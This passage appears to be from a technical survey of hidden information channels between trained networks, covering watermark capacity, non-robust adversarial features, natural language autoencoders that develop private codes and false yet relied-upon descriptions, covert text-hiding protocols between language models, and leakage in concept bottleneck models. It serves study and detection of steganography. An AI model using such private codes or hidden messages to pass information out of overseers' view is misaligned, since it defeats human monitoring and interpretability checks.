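Trained systems carry far less. *Pixel Seal* (2025) describes a common design in which one network adds a string of bits to an image and another recovers it. The public version of Meta's Video Seal, one such system, carries 256 bits. To test whether real-world demands explain the gap, Petrov and colleagues trained Video Seal on a single plain grey image, with no cropping or compression and a loss that penalised only the MSE and errors in the recovered bits. They then compared it with simpler schemes on the same task.

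| Sender and receiver | Message | PSNR | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Seal | 512 bits | 51.5 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal | 1,024 bits | 40.1 dB | 89.6% |
| One linear layer each | 2,048 bits | 40.4 dB | 100% |
| Video Seal on 64 tiles | 32,768 bits | 41.7 dB | 100% |
| Hand-made code | 456,509 bits | 42.0 dB | 100% |

The linear pair learned its code by gradient descent in a twelfth of the training time. The researchers also trained Video Seal on a 32 by 32 image, where it carried 512 bits, the same number as in the full 65,536-pixel image. They then covered the full image with 64 such tiles, each with its own message.

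Despite its 10.4% error rate, the 1,024-bit run still carried at least about 530 bits of information, slightly more than the error-free 512-bit run. This estimate uses the formula 1 − h(p), applied earlier to the dots on the roof.

The shortfall remained on a single grey image, so it cannot be due only to the variety of photographs or the need to survive editing. The hand-made code also shows that the bound is not wildly optimistic. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the architecture and training of current systems cause the shortfall.

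Other trained pairs do much better on photographs. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) assigned each bit to its own block of pixels and trained a sender and receiver on unedited images. With 2-by-2 blocks, the pair carried 16,384 bits at 36 dB and got about six in every 10,000 wrong.

### The cost of surviving edits

A watermark has to remain readable after people crop, rotate or compress the image. To meet this need, Petrov and colleagues built Chunky Seal by making Video Seal's sender about 90 times larger and its receiver about 23 times larger. It carries 1,024 bits in photographs at about 45 dB. Across mild edits, including rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops that keep at least 77% of the image, it reads 99.15% of the bits correctly.

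Gesny and Giboulot (2026) point out in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that high bit accuracy can be misleading. At 99.7% accuracy, more than half of all 256-bit messages contain an error. Chunky Seal reads 99.74% of bits correctly in unedited images, so if the errors are independent, it recovers only about 7% of messages without error. An error-correcting code could correct these errors and still leave room for nearly 1,000 bits.

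Petrov and colleagues also calculated conservative bounds on how many bits a 256 by 256 image can carry at 42 dB if the message must survive a particular edit.

| Edit | Capacity of at least |
|---|---|
| Mildest crop, enlarged to full size | 20,958 bits |
| Harshest crop, enlarged to full size | 904 bits |
| Rotation by 15 to 45 degrees | 14,676 to 16,502 bits |
| Linearized JPEG | 26,273 to 27,020 bits |

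Linearized JPEG is an approximation of JPEG compression, built so that the same mathematics would apply to it. All these figures were calculated for 16 by 16 images and scaled up, and each covers one edit at a time. A less cautious estimate of the capacity is almost 100,000 bits even for the harshest crop, but such estimates can be too high or too low.

The figures in the table are lower limits, meaning that some code can carry at least this many bits. They are useful for designing a watermark, but restricting a hidden code requires an upper limit, and the only safe one here is the 602,000 bits from the ball.

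Gesny and Giboulot (2026) give more specific reasons for the shortfall. In the systems they examined, each number the receiver recovers stands for either 0 or 1, so it carries at most one bit however clear the signal is. Much of the receiver's internal vector also goes unused. They trained a system to use the whole vector, with the same architecture as Pixel Seal except for the receiver's last layer. It carried up to 656 bits at 48 dB, compared with at most 256 for Pixel Seal. Their system still used only two values per number, and they expect that allowing more values would increase the capacity further.

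Misalignment is another obstacle. The receiver of the 16,384-bit code did no better than chance after the image was rotated by 10 degrees or cropped to 80% of its area. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that the size of the change to the image mattered little. With a 64-bit message, halving the brightness and cropping to half the area both reduced the PSNR to about 12 dB. The receiver misread 0.01% of the bits after the brightness change and 49% after the crop, because cropping moves the blocks out of alignment with the receiver. *WARP* (2026), a comparison of 32 watermarking methods, also concludes that robustness is increasingly the main limiting factor.

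A hidden code that passes directly from one network to another doesn't need this robustness, because nobody edits the image on the way. The 16,384 bits that a trained pair carried in photographs are therefore a better guide to its capacity than the 256 or 1,024 bits of a robust watermark.

### Why a network can read what people miss

A receiver can combine evidence from every pixel. Suppose the sender adds 1 to half of the 196,608 values and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a fixed random pattern. To send the opposite bit, it reverses the signs. The receiver multiplies each value by its sign in the pattern and adds up the results. After this multiplication, the sender's changes all have the same sign, so they contribute 196,608 to the total, or −196,608 for the opposite bit. The photograph's own values mostly cancel out because they are unrelated to the pattern. If they typically differ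 from their average by 50 levels, they contribute only about 50 × √196,608, or 22,000. A single linear layer can therefore read the bit easily, even though no value has moved by more than one level.

Ordinary image classifiers also respond to faint patterns, although nobody trained them to read messages. Adversarial examples, like the altered maps that made CycleGAN draw a chosen photograph, exploit this sensitivity. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that help the classifier on ordinary images. Researchers had long regarded the resulting errors as flaws in the classifier.

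They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y f(x) > 0

so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ within some small limit:

average of min over δ of y f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small change to the image can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Training for accuracy alone does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

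To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the new images looked like the originals with wrong labels. They trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

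When they chose the new classes at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, they replaced each class with a fixed other class, so all the dogs might become cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call a dog a cat in the test, but the second network still got 43.7% right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the network got 87.9% right with random classes and 64.4% with fixed ones. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in natural photographs of the new class.

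### Objections and later evidence

The result with random labels might also come from weak traces of ordinary visible features in the alterations, such as a slight blue tint in images altered to look like planes. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so these traces account for a substantial part of the 63.3%. With the fixed labels it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is stronger evidence for non-robust features.

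Some adversarial examples do appear to be mere flaws. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, computed changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes computed in the standard way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran used these changes to repeat the experiment with fixed labels, the second network got only 2.5% of the test photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

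Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each type is. They attacked one network and checked whether the attack also affected four others, trained in the same way from different starting weights. When the attack could change each value by up to three levels out of 255, about 40% of successful examples had little effect on the other networks. At eight levels, 0.2% did. Flaws specific to one network therefore matter most for the faintest changes, while standard attacks that allow larger changes mainly use features that the networks share.

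Researchers still disagree about how useful non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features help little when networks learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. They may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. But for classification with labels, they are also useful outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, and the second network did better than guessing on all of them. On one it reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The new labels were chosen at random, so traces of visible features may explain some of this.

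Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with others, and an attacker can activate many of them a little so that the interference adds up. In small models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. An indirect measure suggested that such training also reduces overlap in a full-sized image network, but Gorton and Lewis could not vary the overlap there directly. Their account is compatible with the relabelling experiment, because features that interfere can also be useful.

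### Natural features and invented signals

Unlike a watermark, a non-robust feature already predicts something in natural images, so networks can learn it independently, without exchanging messages. The sender of a watermark invents its pattern and could have used any other. Training a network only on natural photographs does nothing to make it respond to that pattern, though it could learn to read the watermark from enough marked images and their messages. The texture in CycleGAN's maps is probably invented too, since real maps lack it. Nakkiran's changes also have no counterpart in natural images, but they exploit accidental properties of an existing network.

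Robust training affects natural features and invented signals differently. Its usual form is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images with the most damaging small changes that an attack can find. This makes the classifier rely less on non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues found that the change needed to manipulate the features a network uses rose from about 3 levels to 13. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In one of the medical collections that Mouton and colleagues tested, accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on ordinary images but rose from 25% to 46% on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded versions of them.

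The features remain in the images, and another network can use them. Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove them by rebuilding each training image from only the features that a robust network used. Crawford and colleagues still found non-robust features in images rebuilt this way. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way got 2% of test images right under attacks of eight levels, compared with 62% for a network with adversarial training.

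For an invented signal, the outcome depends on whether the sender also trains. A receiver that ignores changes below a certain size cannot read a fainter signal, but a sender that trains with it can make the signal stronger or put it where the receiver still responds. Watermark designers therefore crop, compress or otherwise alter the images between sender and receiver during training, so that the pair develops a code that survives these changes.

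Training the receiver alone may not help. Bistroń and Piotrowski kept the sender of their 64-bit code fixed and retrained the receiver on images that had gone through light video compression. Its error rate on such images rose from 11% to 20%. They attribute the failure to damage the receiver cannot undo because it happens before the image arrives.

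## What happens when sender and receiver are trained together

Training a sender and receiver on a shared loss can change both the messages and what they stand for. This is how CycleGAN came to hide photographs in the images it generated. A change in meaning is harder to notice in text, because people assume that the receiver gives the words their usual meanings.

### Every relabelling gets the same score

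Joint training adjusts a sender S and a receiver R to make the output R(S(x)) match the input x. The loss compares the two ends of the round trip and never looks at the message in between. Now let π be any one-to-one relabelling of the messages. Suppose the sender applies π before transmitting and the receiver undoes it before reading:

R(π⁻¹(π(S(x)))) = R(S(x))

Every output stays the same, so the loss does too. The mutual information is also unchanged, because a relabelling is reversible.

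In the toy case, the four-digit code has 16 messages, and the number has 16 possible beginnings. A pair of networks can match messages to beginnings in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion. The receiver learns the first four digits under any of them. A person who takes 1011 at face value assumes the networks use the one assignment in which every message is the same as the digits it stands for.

A relabelling can also be partial. If the sender and receiver swap "forest" and "market" but otherwise use ordinary English, a reader sees a fluent description with a wrong detail, while the receiver reconstructs the correct detail.

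The argument shows that keeping the human meanings of words doesn't in itself lower the loss, but it can't be used to predict which code training will reach, because that depends heavily on the starting point. If both networks begin with ordinary English and the receiver already relies on the word "forest", a sender that starts writing "market" instead will raise the loss. But if a word isn't yet helping the receiver, the pair can give it a new meaning without raising the loss.

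### How the receiver's training matters

Freezing the receiver removes most of this freedom, because the sender can only use responses the receiver already has. If the receiver learned from human text, the sender's messages are more likely to keep their ordinary meanings. This isn't guaranteed, because a sender can search for odd inputs that happen to produce the right output, as Chu and colleagues did with their altered maps.

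A receiver trained separately from the sender has had no chance to learn any code the sender invented. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, a blog post proposing a way to make networks explain themselves in words, builds on this. Two networks that learn language separately should both know its ordinary meaning, but each will probably hide extra information in its own way, because no hiding scheme is the obvious choice. If the two are then connected and trained end to end, training at first strengthens their use of ordinary meaning, since that is the only part both can use. With further training, they also develop a shared hidden scheme. The post includes no experiment, and its author concedes that some hiding schemes may be natural for both networks.

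The same reasoning suggests testing for a private code by replacing the jointly trained receiver with one that has never seen the sender's messages. The new receiver should be able to recover information expressed in ordinary language, but not information in the private code.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are the most developed system of this kind. A frozen language model supplies an activation h. The sender describes it in a text z of fewer than 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the receiver estimates h from the text. Training minimises

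average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A receiver that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The text can carry far more information than a reader is likely to notice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry up to 500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits.

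The receiver learns by ordinary regression on descriptions paired with the activations they came from. The sender learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more probable if they reduce the receiver's errors. No gradient passes between the two, and each sender update treats the receiver as a fixed scorer. They still adapt to each other, because the receiver keeps learning from the sender's latest descriptions.

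Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable. Both networks start as copies of the language model (the receiver's copy stops at the layer that produced h), and an unmodified copy wrote nonsense when it received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore added a warm start, in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read text snippets and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet broke off. The sender learned to write these summaries from activations, and the receiver learned to predict activations from the summaries. This alone typically recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising, so the receiver could evidently use text that people could not read.

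*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a second safeguard, a penalty during joint training on the KL divergence between the sender's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. If a token had a one-in-a-million probability after the warm start, always choosing it adds about 20 bits to the divergence. If two wordings were equally likely, using the choice between them to signal something adds only 1 bit, which is also how much information the choice can hide. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish, which is made of unlikely tokens, much more strongly than it discourages a code in natural wording.

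This penalty also does not put an upper bound on the information in the text. The KL bound from earlier needs a reference distribution that is the same for every input, but the reference here is the warm-started sender, whose wording depends on the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar system, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Its penalty compares the sender's text with what the original language model would write without access to the activation. That reference does not depend on the activation, so the average divergence is an upper bound on the information the text carries.

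With both safeguards, joint training raised the recovered variance to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts the researchers expected the activations to contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

A description can score well and still be false. Chalnev notes that training rewards any text that puts the receiver in a state similar to the original one. The receiver is a modified copy of the original model, so repeating the original input would work very well. Chalnev's sender often kept the structure of a situation but changed the details. At one point in a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles.

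### Rewriting the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions before the receiver read them. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the recovered variance only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but these rewrites also removed legible content, so the larger drop is weak evidence of a code. The researchers concluded that their final systems showed little sign of steganography, but they think it likely that enough optimization pressure would eventually produce it.

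These tests can expose a code that depends on word order, punctuation or the choice between synonyms, but they can miss one that depends on false statements, because a faithful translation preserves the falsehood. For example, if "market" stands for a forest, its French translation, "marché", may too.

The descriptions contained many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a false claim usually hurt the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. A related false claim can help the reconstruction without a private code, because it can still convey the topic. For example, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text had never mentioned, but this still conveyed that the text was about Korean historical records.

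### False words that the receiver relies on

To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs to know exactly what each activation could contain. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) therefore trained a small language model from scratch on 120,000 stories that all followed one template. Each story gives a character's name, a place and an object, and only later an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the activation before the activity and ending appeared, so it could not contain them. After a warm start on correct descriptions, a sender and receiver learned to describe these activations in a sentence with all five details.

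In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The sender wrote that Mia was at a market with a mirror and would later paint and find a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one detail of the description at a time.

| Detail in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when changed |
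|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
| shell | no | 0.00 |

The receiver relied mainly on three false words. "Paint" could not have described the activity, because the model had not yet read it, so the word must have stood for something else in the activation.

False wording that the receiver relied on appeared in all five runs of standard training, three with stories and two with marketplace scenes. For details that carried codes, the share of claims the receiver relied on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. Dingeto then swapped in an independent receiver that had never seen the sender's descriptions. Reliance on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The new receiver still relied on true claims, so the drop did not come from its being a worse reader. Another independent receiver, trained on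 differently phrased sentences that shared only the detail words, gave nearly the same result, so the codes were private to the original pair.

The number of possible descriptions suggests why they formed. The five details have 20, 12, 12, 8 and 8 possible values, which allow 184,320 descriptions, or 17.5 bits. Truthfully describing the name, place and object uses 11.5 bits. The other 6 bits are in the words for the activity and ending, which can't truthfully describe anything in the activation, so the sender can use them for whatever else helps the receiver. The activation had also lost some information about the place and object by the time Dingeto recorded it. A sender that can't report those details reliably loses little by using their words for something else.

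### From small models to large ones

Dingeto found a different problem in a natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, a much larger open model. The sender's download page, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, states that the sender and receiver are "intended to be used as a pair", which would be necessary if they shared a private code. But Dingeto's results suggest that they don't share one. The descriptions scored 0.84, and they kept 89% of that score after paraphrasing but only 4% with the content words masked. Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims one by one, and only about 2% of them had a detectable effect on the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share may be higher, but a code in individual false details should have raised it. The receiver seems to depend on the general topic, while many of the specific details are missing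 from the activation.

The synthetic runs show that standard joint training can produce private codes without any reward for secrecy. They don't show how often this happens in large models, which write long, free-form descriptions and start with much stronger English. Dingeto also tested Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text, and found an intermediate case. The receiver relied on 48% of the words that the sender claimed were in the text, but only 6% of those words were there. This matches the synthetic runs, though related but incorrect words could also help a receiver without any private convention.

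### Changing the model that the pair describes

Dingeto tried rewarding the sender for claims that the receiver relied on. The reward rose, but a separate audit showed no improvement, because the sender had mostly put the same content in a different form. Training the language model to move its activations towards their reconstructions was worse because it erased information that a probe had been able to read.

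The remedy that worked, RECAP, also changes the language model but uses facts from outside the pair. During the model's training, simple linear predictors try to read chosen facts, such as the place in a story, from its activations. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. This teaches the model to keep the chosen facts in an easily readable form. New pairs trained on the resulting activations stated these facts correctly almost every time, under both the original and an independent receiver. No codes appeared in any of five runs, and the language model's own loss rose by only 0.001 nats. For the story about Mia, the new sender correctly wrote "forest" and "compass", and changing either word cost about 0.33.

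RECAP doesn't change the loss of the sender and receiver, so a relabelled code would score just as well. It probably works because the warm start teaches correct descriptions, which already give a good reconstruction once the facts are clearly present in the activation. Switching to a private code would then improve the loss very little.

On Pythia-160M the improvement was partial. The share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but the gap between reliance and truth narrowed only from 0.42 to 0.33. Most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP also requires access to the language model's training, and it protects only the facts the developer chose in advance.

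Freezing the receiver after training would not make its score a reliable way to detect false descriptions. Dingeto took descriptions of the RECAP-trained Pythia model and replaced true words with false ones. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173 on average, but the false word that the receiver scored highest lowered it by only 0.022. A probe that read the activation directly still ranked true words above these highest-scoring false words 95% of the time. On the model trained without RECAP, the same kind of probe did no better than chance.

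### A pair that started from false statements

If the starting point largely determines what the words mean, a bad warm start should have lasting effects. Another team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' released training code. They asked Claude for summaries that were related to each snippet but false, and used these for the warm start. After the warm start, the pair recovered 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for a pair that started from ordinary summaries. After joint training, the first pair recovered 0.68 and the second 0.70.

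The false-start pair had nearly caught up, but a Claude model that graded its claims against the text found 99.3% of them implausible, meaning that they were not true of the text. The ordinary pair did only slightly better in absolute terms. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training, even as its reconstructions improved.

One of the team's two explanations is that a few true elements are enough. Claude usually quoted a snippet's last word correctly even when told to make everything false, and that word matters a great deal for the activation. A pair that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, reached 0.67. A separate experiment with Qwen3-8B also suggests this. A small penalty on length made descriptions about 40% shorter but reduced the variance explained by only 0.015, and under the heaviest penalty the sender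 mostly repeated the last few words of the input.

The other explanation is that the false statements vary systematically with the text, and the receiver learns the pattern. The statements might contain signals that no person would notice, as in subliminal learning, where a model acquires another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. Only this explanation involves a hidden code. Both explanations can be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Giving the descriptions to an independent receiver, as Dingeto did, would help separate them.

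Joint training did remove text that was useless to the receiver. In another run, the team added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start, and the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of joint training. A constant sentence carries no information, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. A false statement that varies with the activation can carry information, so joint training may preserve it.

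Both pairs were trained with a fairly small model and 20,000 documents, and the results may improve at a larger scale. In the system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were accurate. Its recovered variance was 0.61, lower than the false-start pair's, so recovered variance is a poor way to compare the truthfulness of different systems.

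Longer training can also improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested what their descriptions revealed. Every test result improved during the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model was solving mathematics problems. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction had displaced this information.

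Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward from a language model that checked claims against the text. This reward differs between relabellings because it depends on what the words mean to a reader outside the pair. Applying it for fifty steps at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is harder to prove false.

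### Private conventions without joint training

Joint training makes it easy for a pair of networks to develop a private code, but two networks can also communicate covertly if they already share a convention. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), researchers give the sending and receiving language models the same rule, such as spelling out a message with the first letters of successive sentences. In *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2026) describe a protocol that hides one meaningful text inside another of equal length, and ordinary models with 8 billion parameters can run it. People designed both schemes. In the terms used earlier, the rule is the shared context K.

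A shared starting point might serve the same purpose without anyone designing it. The sender and receiver of a natural language autoencoder are copies of one model, so they may respond similarly to an unusual phrase even before joint training begins. The experiments with non-robust features showed that even separately trained image networks learn many of the same faint patterns.

This limits what the receiver swap can prove. A drop in reliance, like the one Dingeto found, is good evidence of a private code if true claims survive the swap. But if reliance doesn't drop, the new receiver may share the code. A code that comes naturally to every copy of one model would work between any two of them and look like ordinary meaning, so the test is more informative when the new receiver comes from a different model family and learned from different data.

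## Codes meant to carry only named concepts or actions

A natural language autoencoder can describe anything it finds in an activation. For concept bottleneck models and latent action models, designers instead decide in advance what the code should be about and train the sender to report only that. Both kinds of model let extra information through because the intended content is rarely enough for the receiver's task.

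### Scoring an image on named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor scores an image on the chosen concepts, and a label predictor predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For the x-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For the birds, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and the label was one of 200 species.

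The scores are usually soft, so the label predictor receives a probability such as 0.93 instead of "yes". *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains the problem with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so correct yes-or-no answers cannot tell them apart. But suppose the concept predictor gives every cat 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail, and every dog 0.91 for fur and 0.93 for tail. A person would read all of these scores as "yes", while the label predictor can identify the animal every time by checking which score is higher. If cats and dogs are equally common, the soft scores carry one bit of information about the animal that yes-or-no answers would not.

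The concept loss barely discourages this. Scores of 0.93 and 0.91 raise it by only about 0.0001 nats compared with two scores of 0.92, whereas telling cats from dogs can lower the label predictor's loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is nearly 6,000 times as much. The difference between the scores is also easy to detect. Many label predictors receive logits, the values that are later converted into probabilities, and the logits for these two scores differ by 0.27. Multiplying that difference by 20 is enough to identify the animal with 99.6% confidence.

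### Independent, sequential and joint training

The two parts can learn separately or together, which affects both what the scores contain and what the label predictor can extract from them. The last column gives the share of birds each version misidentified in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% |
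| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept predictor | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from a concept predictor that also trains on the label | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, with λ set to 0.01 for the birds. Of the three concept methods, only joint training rewards the concept predictor for adding information about the label. Its lower error does not prove that the predictor adds any, because the 112 attributes are enough to identify the species and joint training may use them better.

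Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues removed this ambiguity in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) by training x-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the severity grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. A single clinical finding cannot predict the grade that well, so the one number must have carried more than the finding.

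Margeloiu and colleagues judged that independent and sequential models performed about as well as the true concept, but in their results the sequential model's error was never higher than the true concept's and was usually a little lower. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training does leak. They trained a concept predictor to recognise handwritten fours and fives on a set of digits that contained neither, so the right answer was always "no". A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Without leakage it would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

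The concept predictor had finished training before the second task began, so that task could not have influenced its scores. But a soft score also reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with the image's other properties. In sequential training, the label predictor can learn to use this extra information, while joint training can also cause the concept predictor to add more. Independent training leaves the same information in the scores as sequential training does, but the label predictor doesn't learn to use it because it is trained only on true concept values.

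In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was 1 if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured how often a model ranked a random example labelled 1 above a random example labelled 0. A model using only the two true concepts can score at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

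### Rounding the scores

One fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor reads it. Havasi and colleagues recommend such "hard" concepts and address two reasons they lower accuracy. If the list lacks a concept that the task needs, their model adds a few yes-or-no units and learns what they should represent. Each extra unit adds at most one bit, and the model can also predict without them. If concepts depend on each other, as fur and scales do, the model predicts them one at a time, taking the earlier answers into account. They report that these models rival models that use unrounded scores in accuracy and respond much better to corrections.

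Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but many rounded concepts together can still carry a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each dividing the set of possible images in two along an arbitrary plane. A network could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time from the rounded values of 100 such concepts, and 92% of the time from their soft scores.

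### A unit that predicts a concept can also hold something else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Let C be a concept, Z the unit that represents it and X the image. Training increases I(Z; C), so the unit predicts the concept well. But the objective does not limit I(Z; X | C), the information the unit holds about the image beyond the concept, so a unit that stored the entire image would still satisfy the objective.

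The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalises this extra information. It adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each unit and gives the unit a target value t, which is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The penalty is the KL divergence between the unit's distribution and a Gaussian of the same variance centred on the target. As with the KL bound described earlier, its average is at least I(Z; X | C). For an encoder output μ it comes to

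½ (μ − t)² nats

An encoder that used 2.9 for dogs and 3.1 for cats would incur a penalty of only 0.005 nats, but the noise would hide nearly all of the difference. The protection therefore depends on keeping the noise on when the model is in use.

To test the remedy, the researchers left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then measured how much the code reduced uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In one set of images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the list omitted the object's horizontal position.

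| Model | Uncertainty about position removed | Shapes named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

Every model predicted the listed concepts perfectly, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leak. Two models that passed on only hard concepts identified about 24% of the shapes correctly, which is probably close to what the listed concepts allow. If so, the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from information outside the list. Its code also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task, but even the weak penalty eliminated this leak.

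The remedy was much less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The strongest penalty reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

Leakage can also make corrections backfire. When a person sets "fur" to exactly 1, this erases any other information in the score, including information the label predictor used. In some of these experiments, ordinary concept bottleneck models made more errors after several of their concepts were corrected.

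### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, agrees that these codes leak but disputes that designers should always try to stop it. He distinguishes two kinds of leakage, a distinction he credits to earlier work that includes *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Inter-concept leakage means that the unit for one concept holds more information about another concept than the true value of the first would provide. If the fur score reveals whether the animal has claws, beyond what having fur implies, that is inter-concept leakage. Task leakage means that the unit holds more information about the label than the true concept does, as when the fur score identifies a cat. For a concept Cᵢ, its unit Zᵢ, another concept Cⱼ and the label Y, the definitions are

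inter-concept leakage: I(Zᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

task leakage: I(Zᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

He mainly argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so the image holds information about the label that a model restricted to the concepts cannot use. He demonstrated this with the bird photographs, keeping only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts almost as well.

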